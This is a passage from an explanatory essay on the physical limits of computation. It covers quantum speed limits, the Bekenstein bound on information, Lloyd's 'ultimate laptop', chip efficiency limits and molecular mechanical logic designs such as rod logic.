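Jordan doubts that computation can be arbitrarily fast, and suggests that the limit comes from how densely qubits can be packed and how fast signals travel between them. Light takes 7 × 10^-19 seconds to travel between qubits 0.2 nanometres apart, which is about the spacing of atoms in a solid.

### Counting with one qubit

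In *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (2017), Nikolai Sinitsyn reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler device. The computer reads a long string of 0s and 1s and keeps track of the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 200. At the end it must name either 0 or 100, choosing one that is not the remainder. If the remainder is 37, either answer is acceptable.

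An ordinary computer would keep the running count in eight bits and flip at least one of them for each 1 that arrived. Sinitsyn's computer is a single spin, and a magnetic pulse turns it by 1.8 degrees for each 1. After 100 pulses the spin points the opposite way, and after 200 it is back at the start. A measurement at the end rules out a remainder of 100 (when the count is divided by 200) if it finds the spin in its starting direction, or a remainder of 0 if it finds the spin in the opposite direction. Each pulse turns the spin by a hundredth of a full flip, so it takes a hundredth of the time a full flip would take with a pulse of the same strength.

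Measuring the spin cannot give the remainder itself, because most of the spin's 200 directions are not orthogonal to one another. The small errors in each turn also build up, and the precision needed grows with the square root of the length of the string. Sinitsyn estimated that a trapped calcium ion could handle about 10,000 digits with a 10% chance of error, or about 1% if the majority result from three ions were used. The problem is contrived, and Sinitsyn's suggested use for it is cheating at an unusual form of online roulette, but a single working example is enough to refute a universal law.

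Jordan's example didn't persuade Sinitsyn, who thought the comparison might be unfair because the example simulates a circuit of gates, and a process may well need less energy than the gates used to describe it. But Jordan's machine does produce the circuit's output, so it is still a counterexample to the claim that every gate needs a certain amount of energy.

### What the bound still limits

Later work accepts that the assumption about orthogonal states is needed. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) agrees with Jordan that energy alone does not determine computing speed. Physicists studying black holes had used Lloyd's limit to estimate how fast a black hole's quantum state can grow more complex. Cottrell and Montero (2017), in *Complexity Is Simple!*, found that a large black hole, modelled as a circuit that applies one gate at a time, must use gates that do not produce orthogonal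 states, so Lloyd's proof does not cover it. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2021) reports that some theoretical models of black holes exceed the proposed limit.

The Margolus–Levitin bound limits how many distinguishable states a system can pass through each second. It also limits any computer that stores the result of every step in a form it could reliably read, which includes all ordinary digital computers. It is not a general limit on the number of quantum gates per joule.

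The exceptions make little difference to estimates that start from a computer's whole mass. A calcium ion that takes a microsecond to flip is about 4 × 10^19 times slower than its rest energy would allow, so dividing the flip into even a million smaller steps leaves it far below that limit. In Jordan's machine, the gate rate depends on how strongly the qubits interact. To beat a limit based on the machine's full mc², the energy of those interactions would have to exceed the rest energy of the qubits, and no known hardware comes close. The speed of a computer made of ordinary matter depends far more on how much of its rest energy it can actually use.

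## How much information can a piece of matter hold?

Energy limits how fast matter can compute, and the number of states it can be in limits how much it can remember. Anything with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits, just as a row of m switches with 2^m settings can store m bits. Since entropy is S = k ln W, a piece of matter can hold

I = S/(k ln 2) bits,

where k ln 2 is 9.57 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin.

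A kilogram of graphite at room temperature has an entropy of about 480 joules per kelvin, or 5 × 10^25 bits, which is almost exactly one bit per atom. Water has about four bits per atom. Lloyd points out that the entropy used to calculate capacity is the entropy the matter would have in thermal equilibrium. A memory in use is in one known state, so its entropy is zero, but its capacity depends on how many other states it could have been in.

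Hotter matter has more states available, so the figure for graphite is not an upper limit. The upper limit is the most entropy that any object of a given size and energy could have.

### The Bekenstein bound

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed an answer in 1981. An object with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits.

The energy in the Bekenstein bound includes the rest energy, mc². A ball of cork with a radius of 10 cm weighs about a kilogram, and its bound is 2.6 × 10^42 bits. Doubling either the mass or the radius would double the bound.

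Bekenstein's argument used black holes. As a graduate student in 1972, he had argued that a black hole must have entropy, since otherwise people could break the second law of thermodynamics by throwing hot gas into one. He proposed that this entropy is proportional to the area A of the horizon, the surface from which nothing can return. Stephen Hawking's later work showed that the entropy is kA/4ℓ², where ℓ is the Planck length, 1.6 × 10^-35 metres. The *generalised second law* states that the entropy of black holes plus the entropy of everything outside them never falls.

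Suppose someone tries to break this law by putting a box full of entropy into a black hole while adding as little energy as possible, so that the horizon hardly grows. Bousso (2018), in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, explains why the attempt fails:

1. The experimenter lowers the box slowly on a rope, and its weight drives a generator at the top. The closer the box gets to the horizon, the less energy it has left to add to the hole.
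2. The box has a radius R, so its centre can get no closer than R before its underside goes in. By then it has a fraction R/2r of its original energy, where r is the radius of the hole. For the cork ball and a hole as heavy as the Sun, that is about one part in 60,000.
3. The experimenter lets go. The hole gains energy ER/2r, which raises its entropy by 2πkRE/ħc. The hole's radius cancels out, because a larger hole receives less energy but gains more entropy from each joule.
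4. The box's entropy has vanished from the outside world. The total has not fallen only if the box held no more than 2πkRE/ħc, and dividing by k ln 2 gives the bound in bits.

The strength of gravity cancels out too, so the bound should apply to a box that never goes near a black hole.

### Attempts to break it

William Unruh and Robert Wald objected that a box hanging near a horizon would float. Radiation near the hole pushes harder on the bottom of the box than on the top, so the rope does less work and more energy goes into the hole. In their view, this protects the second law whatever the box contains, so the bound does not follow. Bekenstein replied in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* (2004) that the floating matters only when the box is about its own size away from the horizon, so the argument still works with a somewhat larger number in place of 2π. In another version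 of his argument, the box falls freely from far away. Bekenstein's *Black holes and information theory* shows that this version gives a bound weaker than the original by a factor of less than a hundred.

Other physicists looked for objects that would exceed the bound. Don Page imagined a sphere divided by metal walls into n thin shells, with one photon in one of the shells. Adding shells gives the photon more places to be while its energy stays about the same, so its entropy should eventually pass the bound. Bekenstein answered that the walls are part of the object, so their energy counts too. Metal blocks light only if it contains enough charged particles, and the mass of those particles raises the bound, 2πRE/ħc, above 2n⁴. With ten shells, the bound is over 20,000, while the photon's entropy, ln 3n, is 3.4.

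The E in the bound on information is therefore all the energy that gravitates, whereas the Margolus–Levitin bound on speed uses only the energy above the ground state. Bousso remarks that including the energy of every wall and container could make the bound on information trivial, because hardly any system would then come close to it.

### What Casini proved

A more serious problem is that nature might have many kinds of photon. If a particle could be any of n kinds, its identity would carry log₂ n bits without extra energy. With enough kinds, a particle could carry more information than any fixed bound allows.

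The bound also lacked a precise definition. In quantum field theory, even empty space fluctuates, and the fluctuations on the two sides of any boundary are correlated. These correlations make the entropy of either side alone infinite.

Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, dealt with both problems by subtraction. He took the entropy of a region and subtracted the entropy it would have if it were empty. On the other side of the inequality, he replaced RE with a single quantity, in the simplest case the energy weighted by its distance from the boundary, and again subtracted the value for empty space. The difference between the two sides is the *relative entropy*, which measures how easily an observer inside the region could tell its contents from empty space. Relative entropy is never negative, so the bound always holds.

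Adding more kinds of particle does not raise the limit, because each kind also adds fluctuations to empty space. These fluctuations make the signal harder to pick out, and the subtracted entropy levels off at the bound.

This proof does not rely on black holes, and Casini concluded that the bound puts no new restriction on quantum physics. The result is also narrower than the usual summary suggests. The weighted energy is 2πRE only for certain shapes and positions, and for some theories it is about half that for an object at the centre of a sphere. The proof also leaves out the object's own gravity. Both sides of Casini's inequality can be negative, as *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) notes, so the inequality is hard to interpret as a limit on storage capacity.

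Later proofs use a formula closer to the original. Longo (2024), in *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT*, showed that the relative entropy of a state inside a region of width 2R is at most 2πRE/ħc. Hollands, Longo and Morsella (2026), in *Bekenstein's bound for wave packets*, proved a similar limit for waves that lie wholly inside the region and found that it can fail for waves that extend beyond it. The mathematics supports Bekenstein's formula, but for specific quantities that are not quite the same as the number of bits on a disk.

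### Which kinds of information it limits

In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) tested the bound on messages. In their model, Alice stays still and sends a message by creating a particle of one of d kinds. Bob accelerates steadily, so part of space is hidden from him. Empty space also looks to him like a warm gas, which obscures some of the signal.

Ordinary bits and qubits stayed within the bound set by the energy Bob received, but *zero-bits*, a weaker kind of quantum information, could exceed it. Zero-bits let Bob check whether the message was one particular state, but not recover an unknown message in full. However strong the noise, Alice could send at least log₂ d zero-bits per particle, where d is the number of kinds of particle. That is about ten for 1,000 kinds, and it grows without limit as d increases. Hayden and Wang therefore describe as "folklore rather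 than established fact" the idea that the bound limits all information.

Their counterexample restricts only the receiver. When they also restricted where Alice could act and how much energy she could use, the bound applied to zero-bits too. A computer's memory is closer to the second case, because the machinery that writes the data and the machinery that reads it are in the same place. I see no reason in their result to doubt the bound for ordinary stored bits.

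### Black holes and surface area

A black hole of mass m has a radius of 2Gm/c² and an energy of mc². Putting these into the Bekenstein bound gives 4πGm²/(ħc ln 2) bits, which is exactly the hole's entropy. Only a hole without spin or electric charge reaches the bound. Bekenstein suggests that black holes have so much entropy because an outside observer can measure only their mass, charge and spin, and cannot tell what kind of matter went in or how its particles were arranged.

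A black hole's radius is proportional to its mass, so doubling the mass doubles both its radius and its energy, which quadruples the information it can hold. Its capacity is therefore proportional to its surface area. A black hole with a radius of 10 cm would hold 1.7 × 10^68 bits and weigh as much as 11 Earths.

Leonard Susskind extended the area limit to other objects. If an object that fits inside a sphere collapses into a black hole, the black hole's horizon is smaller than the sphere. Total entropy cannot fall, so the object held no more entropy than a black hole the size of the sphere would.

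The maximum amount of information a region can hold grows with its surface area, whereas the capacity of ordinary storage grows with volume. A warehouse twice as wide, long and high holds eight times as many disks. A large enough store would therefore exceed the area limit, but it would collapse into a black hole before reaching that size. A ball of water would become a black hole at a radius of about 400 million kilometres, well beyond the orbit of Mars. At 10^25 bits per kilogram, it would hold about 3 × 10^63 bits, far below the area limit of 3 × 10^93 bits.

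Nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, but astronomers have tested Hawking's related theorem that the total horizon area cannot shrink when black holes merge. *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (2025) reports that, in a merger detected in 2025, the final black hole had a larger horizon area than the original two combined, with a significance of 4.8 or 3.7 standard deviations depending on the method. Physicists have proved the generalised second law only for cases where the effects of quantum gravity are small.

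### How far ordinary matter falls short

Quantum computers already store bits on single atoms and nuclei, and Lloyd sees no physical reason why a solid could not hold one bit per atom. That would be about 10^25 bits per kilogram. Here is what a one-kilogram ball with a radius of 10 cm could hold with different kinds of memory:

| What the ball contains | Bits |
|---|---|
| Hard drives (36 terabytes each, about 700 grams) | 4 × 10^14 |
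| Memory cards (2 terabytes each, about a quarter of a gram) | 6 × 10^16 |
| DNA, with ten copies of each strand | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Atoms holding one bit each | 10^25 |
| Light and other radiation, with no solid matter left | about 10^31 |
| Anything at all (the Bekenstein bound) | 2.6 × 10^42 |

The drive and card are products from around 2025. The DNA figure comes from a 2020 experiment by Lee Organick and colleagues, who recovered files from samples with about ten copies of each strand, a density of 17 exabytes per gram. This figure excludes the equipment for writing and reading the DNA, which weighs far more than the DNA itself.

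Atomic memories store even more bits per unit of area. In 2016 Sander Otte's group at Delft University of Technology stored a kilobyte by moving chlorine atoms on a copper surface at −196 °C. Each bit took up the space of about ten atoms in the top layer. The number of bits per kilogram is of little use here, because nearly all the mass was in the copper underneath.

A one-kilogram black hole would hold only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, fewer than a kilogram of memory cards can hold. It would hold as much as the Bekenstein bound allows, but that bound is low because the hole's radius is hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton's.

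A tighter limit by Gilad Gour, which Bekenstein cites, explains the gap between 10^31 and 10^42. It applies to systems whose entropy grows in proportion to their size, and is roughly (RE/ħc)^(3/4). For the ball, this is about 10^31, close to the memory of Lloyd's ultimate laptop. For anything that must remain solid, one bit per atom is a much better guide than the Bekenstein bound.

### Why memories use many atoms per bit

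A hard drive stores bits in magnetic grains, which have to cross an energy barrier to flip. In iron-platinum, the alloy in the newest drives, each atom adds roughly 0.02 kT to the barrier at room temperature. A grain of 2,000 atoms has a barrier of about 40 kT. If random thermal motion gives it a billion chances to flip each second, it will go about seven years on average before flipping. A grain of 1,000 atoms has half the barrier and flips after about half a second.

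A majority vote among three independent copies, like the one among Sinitsyn's three ions, also reduces errors. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong about three times in a million.

Cooling lowers kT, so fewer atoms are needed to hold a bit. In 2017 researchers at IBM kept a bit on a single holmium atom for hours, a few degrees above absolute zero. Strong chemical bonds can also reduce the number of atoms needed, even at room temperature. Breaking a typical bond between two carbon atoms takes about 140 kT, which is why DNA can keep its sequence for years without thousands of atoms per bit. But DNA is slow to write because each new letter needs a chemical reaction, while a hard drive can flip a magnetic grain in about a billionth of a second.

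## What would a one-kilogram computer at the limits be like?

In 2000 Lloyd applied the limits on both speed and memory to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". Its speed and memory follow from well-tested physics if we accept his starting assumptions, which are very generous.

### Speed and memory

A kilogram has a rest energy (mc²) of 8.99 × 10^16 joules, and the Margolus–Levitin bound allows 2E/πħ simple operations per second. With ħ at 1.055 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, that gives

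2 × (8.99 × 10^16) / (3.142 × 1.055 × 10^-34) = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

The volume makes no difference to the speed, but it does affect the memory. A given amount of energy has the most entropy when none of it is locked up in the mass of particles, so Lloyd treated the whole kilogram as light filling the litre:

1. Light in a closed box of volume V has energy π²V(kT)⁴/15ħ³c³. For a litre to contain 9 × 10^16 joules, the temperature must be 5.9 × 10^8 K.
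2. The entropy of this light is 4E/3T, or 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin.
3. Dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits.

Lloyd left out other light particles, such as neutrinos, but including them would add little capacity. Capacity grows only as the fourth root of the number of kinds of particle, so a computer with 10,000 times as many kinds would hold ten times as many bits. If the bits share the operations equally, each one flips 2.5 × 10^19 times a second, about ten billion times the clock rate of an ordinary processor.

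### A bomb in a box

The inside of the ultimate laptop would be about 40 times as hot as the centre of the Sun, and its light would press on the walls with about a thousand times the pressure at the Sun's centre. No known material could contain the light, and without walls it would escape in about a third of a nanosecond. Science News' *Going to digital extremes* describes the fastest version as turning all its mass into energy on its "first and only run". In Scientific American's *Black Hole Computers*, Lloyd and the physicist Jack Ng compare a kilogram of matter converted entirely to energy with a 20-megaton hydrogen bomb.

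The ultimate laptop would look like a ball of hot plasma from outside, but unlike a bomb, it has zero entropy because its user knows the exact state of everything inside it.

### The cost of correcting errors

Even if every step were reversible, the laptop would still have to get rid of its errors. Lloyd supposed that it would radiate the faulty bits away as light at its own temperature.

At 5.9 × 10^8 K, each square metre of surface radiates 6.7 × 10^27 watts. A one-litre cube has six faces of 0.01 square metres, so it would radiate 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun. (Lloyd's text gives the surface area as 0.01 square metres, but his power figure requires all six faces.) This light could carry away about 7 × 10^40 bits a second, so a laptop performing 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second could remove the bits produced by errors only if fewer than about one operation in 10^10 went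 wrong.

It would also have to take in as much power as it gave off, which would mean converting about 4.5 million tonnes of fuel entirely into energy every second. Lloyd concluded that such a machine would need to run below the maximum speed that physics allows.

Better cooling would hardly help, because even if every bit in the machine flew straight outwards at the speed of light, only about 10^41 bits could leave each second.

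Lloyd's limit on errors is also too lenient, because it allows one bit per error and ignores the information needed to record where each error happened. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) include this information in their formula, which gives an average of about ε log₂(1/ε) bits of waste per operation if a fraction ε of operations go wrong. For the ultimate laptop, this lowers the tolerable error rate to about 3 in 10^12.

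### What Lloyd assumed

The figure of 5.4 × 10^50 depends on several assumptions:

- **All the mass becomes usable energy.** Lloyd's calculation lets protons and neutrons turn into light. He justified this by noting that a black hole could form inside the computer and evaporate, which would not preserve their number.
- **Each operation takes the machine to a new distinguishable state.** As Jordan showed, a quantum computer can avoid this, so the figure is not a strict limit on quantum gates.
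- **Someone has perfect control.** The user has to set the exact state of 10^31 bits, guide them through every step and keep out all disturbance from outside.
- **The particles' interactions can carry out the user's program.**

Lloyd had some evidence for the last of these. Almost any quantum system can in principle run any program if someone can control how its parts interact. The electrical force between two charged particles is enough to perform a logic operation, which takes about 215 times as long as light takes to travel between the particles.

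The assumption of perfect control is much harder to defend. Each bit in the ultimate laptop has only about half a kT of energy, while an ordinary chip needs about 46 kT for reliable signals. If some of the laptop's energy became random heat, the bits would have almost no protection from it. Lloyd acknowledged that nobody could control such a system with existing methods, and that designers of quantum computers choose low energies and temperatures because these make control easier.

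His example of a computation under extreme conditions falls far short of such a computer. When two heavy nuclei collide in a particle accelerator, there is time for about 10,000 operations on about 10,000 bits. Physicists could "program" the collision by choosing how the nuclei move beforehand, but it would compute only its own result.

Lloyd thought the memory limit would be easier to approach than the speed limit, though he doubted that anyone would reach either. If computers kept improving at the rate of the late twentieth century, they would match the ultimate laptop in about 250 years, but he considered that highly unlikely.

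### Squeezing the laptop into a black hole

Compressing the laptop leaves its energy unchanged, so it can still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. At a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres it becomes a black hole, which can hold only 3.8 × 10^16 bits. Each bit then flips about 10^34 times a second. A signal can travel around the hole in less time than a bit takes to flip, so the hole works like a single very fast processor.

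The user would run a program by encoding it in the matter that forms the black hole. The answer would come out in the Hawking radiation, the light and particles that the black hole gives off as it evaporates. This works only if the radiation carries information about what went in. Scientific American reported in 2004 that most physicists thought it did, and that Hawking had come to agree.

Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, long enough for 10^32 operations. All the AI chips in the world perform about that many in one or two months. The black hole's lifetime depends on how many kinds of particle it can emit, and nobody knows how many exist at its temperature of 10^23 K, so Lloyd treated 10^32 operations as an upper bound. The Scientific American article gives a lifetime of 10^-21 seconds, which would allow about 5 × 10^29 operations.

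By 2025 Lloyd was more doubtful. He and Reilly point out that a black hole performs far more operations than it has bits, so it soon runs out of room for the waste from correcting errors. With 10^32 operations and about 10^16 bits, it could tolerate roughly one error per 10^16 operations. Nobody could begin to read the answer until half the hole's life had passed, and unscrambling the radiation might take an enormous computation. Reilly and Lloyd find it hard to imagine how anyone could program a black hole or decode its output, even in principle.

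### Does gravity set a tighter limit?

Lloyd's speed calculation uses ordinary quantum mechanics, which treats time as exact. In *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005), Gambini, Porto and Pullin argue that no real clock is exact, and that this limits quantum computers too.

*Holographic Quantum Foam* (Steinbring and Ng, 2026) explains the limit with a clock of mass m that measures a distance l by timing a flash of light. Quantum mechanics makes the clock's position uncertain by at least about √(ħl/mc), so a heavier clock is better. But the clock's gravity distorts the distance by about Gm/c², which favours a lighter one. The smallest total error is about l^(1/3) ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ is the Planck length. The same argument gives an error of at least about 10^-29 seconds in measuring one second.

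A quantum gate timed by an imperfect clock sometimes runs slightly too long or too short, and the resulting error grows with the energy in the gate. If one gate had all the laptop's energy, Gambini and colleagues' formula would give an error probability of 10^9, far above the maximum possible value of 1, so the gate would be useless. They calculate that a machine using one gate at a time could perform at most 10^42 operations per second, and a parallel machine or a black hole at most 10^47.

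The parallel figure seems too low for Lloyd's design. Gambini and colleagues divide the energy among 10^10 gates, a number they take from Lloyd's comparison of signal time with flipping time, but Lloyd's laptop spreads its energy over 2 × 10^31 bits. At that energy per bit, their formula gives an error rate of about 10^-31 per operation, far below what the machine could tolerate. Their argument is a problem for a computer that concentrates its energy in a few gates, but not for one that spreads it evenly.

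Physicists also dispute the limit on clocks. Baez and Olson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Measurements of Distance*, argued that fixing the clock to a heavy rod would get around the limit. Ng and van Dam, in *Comment on "Uncertainty in measurements of distance"*, replied that the rod then counts as part of the clock, and that such a massive clock would overwhelm the tiny effect being measured.

Astronomers have looked for signs of the same uncertainty in space itself, which might blur images of very distant objects. *Probing Spacetime Foam with Extragalactic Sources of High-Energy Photons* (2022) found that gamma rays from distant galaxies provide strong evidence against blurring of the predicted size, and may rule it out. But Steinbring and Ng think an exceptionally bright gamma-ray burst seen in 2022 is consistent with the prediction. Even if astronomers clearly found no blurring, the uncertainty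 could still exist, because the fluctuations in space might cancel out along the light's path.

Gravity also limits how fast a given volume can compute, because too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. According to Hsu, in *Physical limits on information processing*, the maximum rate grows with the cube root of the volume. For a litre, this is about 10^77 operations per second. Reaching that rate would take several times the mass of the Earth, so this limit doesn't constrain a one-kilogram machine.

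A user might try to get around the speed limit by accelerating away in a rocket and meeting the computer again later. The user would have aged less than the computer, so it would seem to have worked faster. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, show that this gain is finite. Empty space looks warm to an accelerating traveller, and one who can survive temperatures only up to T gains at most a factor of e^(πkTτ/ħ) during a trip that takes time τ by the traveller's own clock. At 300 K the exponent grows by about 10^14 every second, so the limit still allows enormous speed-ups.

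### A kilogram that stays solid

Lloyd also estimated what a kilogram of ordinary matter could do without turning into radiation. At one bit per atom, it would hold about 10^25 bits. By his estimate, electric and magnetic forces could flip each bit about 10^15 times a second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second.

Flipping a bit that fast takes about 1.7 × 10^-19 joules, comparable to the energy of a chemical bond. All 10^25 bits together would need about 1.7 million joules, less than half the energy released by a kilogram of TNT. The estimate is so far below 5.4 × 10^50 because this is only about one 50-billionth of the kilogram's rest energy.

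Gambini and colleagues calculate that imperfect clocks would limit this machine to 10^39 operations per second if it concentrated its energy on one operation at a time, but that it could reach the full 10^40 by working in parallel. That would still be hundreds of trillions of times the speed of all the world's AI chips combined. Lloyd's estimate assumes that nearly every atom in the kilogram holds a bit, which leaves almost no material for wiring or cooling.

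## What could a computer made of ordinary atoms achieve?

Lloyd's 10^40 operations per second is an upper limit for a kilogram of matter that stays solid, and he gives no design for reaching it. Several researchers have designed computers with parts only a few atoms wide, but the speeds they calculate are much lower. The best way to arrange matter depends on the task, though futurists often call the material of such computers "computronium", as if it were a single substance.

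### Where the word comes from

The idea goes back to 1991, when Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus of MIT proposed "programmable matter". EPFL, a Swiss university, describes it as a mass of tiny computing elements spread through space, each exchanging signals only with its nearest neighbours. The same block could imitate flowing water or a growing crystal, depending on the rules loaded into its elements.

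The two had already begun building a machine on this principle, called CAM-8. *Toffoli vita* (Toffoli, 2021) dates the work to 1987–1993. The machine used conventional electronics and could in principle grow indefinitely by adding more of the same units.

When someone on a mailing list asked where the word "computronium" came from, Leitl (1998) quoted a passage by Margolus. In it, Margolus expects the most powerful computers of the distant future to be large crystals of identical reversible elements, because identical elements are easier to design, build, test and control. The word later came to mean the best possible computing matter, which is a much more ambitious idea.

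### Why there is no best material

A material that stores data densely may be slow to read. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) describes a theoretical diamond memory in which missing atoms represent data. It could hold 176 bits per cubic nanometre, one for each position an atom could occupy, though it might have to be very cold to keep the gaps from moving. A memory made of sliding diamond-like rods would hold about 1/18,000 as much data in the same space, but a computer could read it at 10 billion bits per second.

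DNA also stores data densely, but it makes a poor processor. Chemists have built logic gates from it, but a typical gate takes minutes to work because the strands have to drift through water until they meet (Seet 2022, *Design and Simulation of Reversible Molecular Mechanical Logic Gates and Circuits*). Light travels between gates as fast as anything can, but it interacts so weakly with matter that an optical gate needs far more energy than a transistor.

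Speed matters most when the steps of a job must be done one after another, because adding material doesn't help. Electrons suit such jobs better than moving parts made of atoms, since atoms are thousands of times heavier. Freitas estimates that mechanical switches could operate at most about once every 50 trillionths of a second, and that electronic ones might be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. For a job that splits into many parts, a slow reversible machine may be better.

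### How much better ordinary chips could get

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient conventional transistor chips could become. They considered multiplication of 4-bit numbers, which takes less energy than the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, and added up two main costs:

1. **Switching transistors.** Each switch would take between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, or about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one calculation. That gives a minimum of 30 switches, or up to 3,000 with the circuits that control the multiplier.
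2. **Charging wires.** Each switch also charges at least one wire, which takes an energy of CV², where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, and so a lower C. Cutting the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would reduce this energy by a factor of 49.

Voltage can't fall much further. Transistors can in theory switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor that is on would carry only about four times as much current as one that is off. Ho and colleagues think correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings.

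The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOPs per joule. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy as multiplying 4-bit numbers, so the equivalent 16-bit estimate is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOPs per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way, so the possible improvement ranges from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Newer chips have achieved a little of this improvement. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit FLOPs per second on 1,000 watts, which makes it about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100.

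A complete computer would do worse than this limit, because the estimate covers mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. On present chips, a 16-bit FLOP takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Sending one bit across the chip takes 600 femtojoules, and fetching one from the main memory takes about 5,000. The estimate also excludes reversible circuits, optical connections and carbon nanotubes, so the limit applies to one technology, not to electronics in general.

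Ho and colleagues do not estimate speed per kilogram, but the H100's silicon can be used to calculate a rough current figure. The silicon has an area of 814 square millimetres and, at the usual thickness of about three-quarters of a millimetre, weighs 1.5 grams. A kilogram of it would perform about 7 × 10^17 FLOPs per second and give off nearly 500 kilowatts of heat. A single H100 weighs a kilogram or more with its circuit board and heat sink, so the whole product performs at most about 10^15 FLOPs per second per kilogram.

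### Why small switches often fail as computers

Chemists and physicists have made many switches smaller than a transistor. In *Molecular Electronics*, Xue and Ratner explain why so few types of switch have been used to build general-purpose computers. Researchers in a laboratory can pick a few good devices and adjust them until they work, but in a computer, millions of slightly different devices have to pass signals to one another, and small errors build up from one to the next.

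To prevent this, each device must restore a weakened signal to full strength and be able to drive several others without being affected by disturbances from them. Xue and Ratner found that only relays, vacuum tubes and transistors had met all these requirements. Any atomic-scale design must meet them too.

In *Wires, switches, and wiring*, Heath (2000) hoped to use chemistry to assemble an electronic computer from molecules. The target was 10^18 bit operations per second per watt without reversible logic, or 10^-18 joules per operation. That is no better than the upper end of Ho and colleagues' range for a transistor, so building from molecules would not by itself save much energy.

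### Rod logic

The best-known mechanical design is the rod logic of K. Eric Drexler, an early advocate of building machines atom by atom. His MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), preceded the book *Nanosystems* (1992), which made the design widely known.

Rod logic uses sliding rods about a nanometre wide, with knobs on them. Two rods cross at right angles. Depending on which of two positions the first rod is in, its knob either blocks the second rod or lets it slide. A clock mechanism pulls on the second rod, and whether that rod moves is the output, which can in turn block or free other rods. With two input rods, the arrangement makes a NAND gate (an AND gate with its output reversed), and engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates.

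Freitas gives the figures for Drexler's standard example, a complete processor with a million gates and 10,000 one-bit registers:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Size | a cube about 400 nanometres wide |
| Mass | about 10^-16 kilograms |
| Speed | about 10^9 instructions per second |
| Power | about 60 billionths of a watt |

A kilogram of these processors would perform 10^25 instructions per second, at about 2 × 10^16 instructions per joule. If an instruction is about as much work as a 16-bit FLOP, the processors would be over 10,000 times as efficient as an H100, but only about 60 times as efficient as Ho and colleagues' limit for ordinary chips. The kilogram would give off 600 megawatts of heat, about as much power as a medium-sized power station produces.

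Each gate gives off 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, well below the Landauer limit, which is possible because moving a rod need not erase anything. Resetting a register does erase a bit, so if all 10,000 registers reset once per cycle, they must give off at least 2.9 × 10^-17 joules, about half the processor's total. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* also reports computer scientist Ralph Merkle's suggestion that nearly reversible operations could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold. Avoiding erasure alone could not achieve that, because the gates account for about a fifth of the heat.

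These numbers come from calculations, and nobody has built the processor. The estimates have also changed considerably. Merkle (1989), in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10^-24 joules*, estimated that rod logic would release about 10^-21 joules of heat per gate operation, nearly 80 times the later figure.

### The sugar cube

In a 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom credited Drexler with a design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, excluding power supply and cooling, that would carry out 10^21 instructions per second.

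A cubic centimetre has room for 1.6 × 10^13 of Drexler's standard processors, which together would perform 1.6 × 10^22 instructions per second. If the processors work as designed, the quoted figure is modest, because reaching it would take only about a sixteenth of that volume.

Cooling is harder. At 10^21 instructions per second, the cube would give off about 60 kilowatts. Removing that heat would take a quarter of a litre of water every second, warming by 60 °C as it passed through. A fully packed cube would give off nearly a megawatt and need four litres a second. In Drexler's design, a coolant flows through branching channels at close to the speed of sound. The pumps, the radiator and the 60-kilowatt power supply would all be much larger than a sugar cube.

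### Computing with hinges

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes a computer made entirely of stiff bars and hinges, so it has no sliding parts to rub against each other.

Its basic part is the "lock", which consists of two hinged frames with a bar between them. Both frames start upright, and either can lean to the right. Once one leans, the angle of the bar jams the other. If upright is 0 and leaning is 1, a lock can therefore be at 00, 10 or 01 but never at 11. The other part, the "balance", is a bar with a lock at each end. When the clock pushes the middle of the balance, only the end attached to the free lock can move. The locks determine where the push goes, and combinations of locks and balances can make any logic gate.

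The design addresses two of Xue and Ratner's requirements. A small force on one side of a lock can hold back a large force on the other, which restores weak signals. The clock has four stages, so at any moment a force can pass between at most two neighbouring cells before it reaches a jammed lock.

In the molecular version, the bars are carbon nanotubes and the hinges are single chemical bonds. One lock has 120,695 atoms and weighs 1.8 × 10^-21 kilograms. In simulations at 100 megahertz, a single hinge lost 2.4 × 10^-27 joules to friction. A whole lock has several hinges, so it would lose about ten times that, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the Landauer limit. A kilogram of locks would make 6 × 10^28 movements per second. A kilogram of rod logic could make up to 10^31 gate movements per second, because its gates are lighter and its clock is ten times faster.

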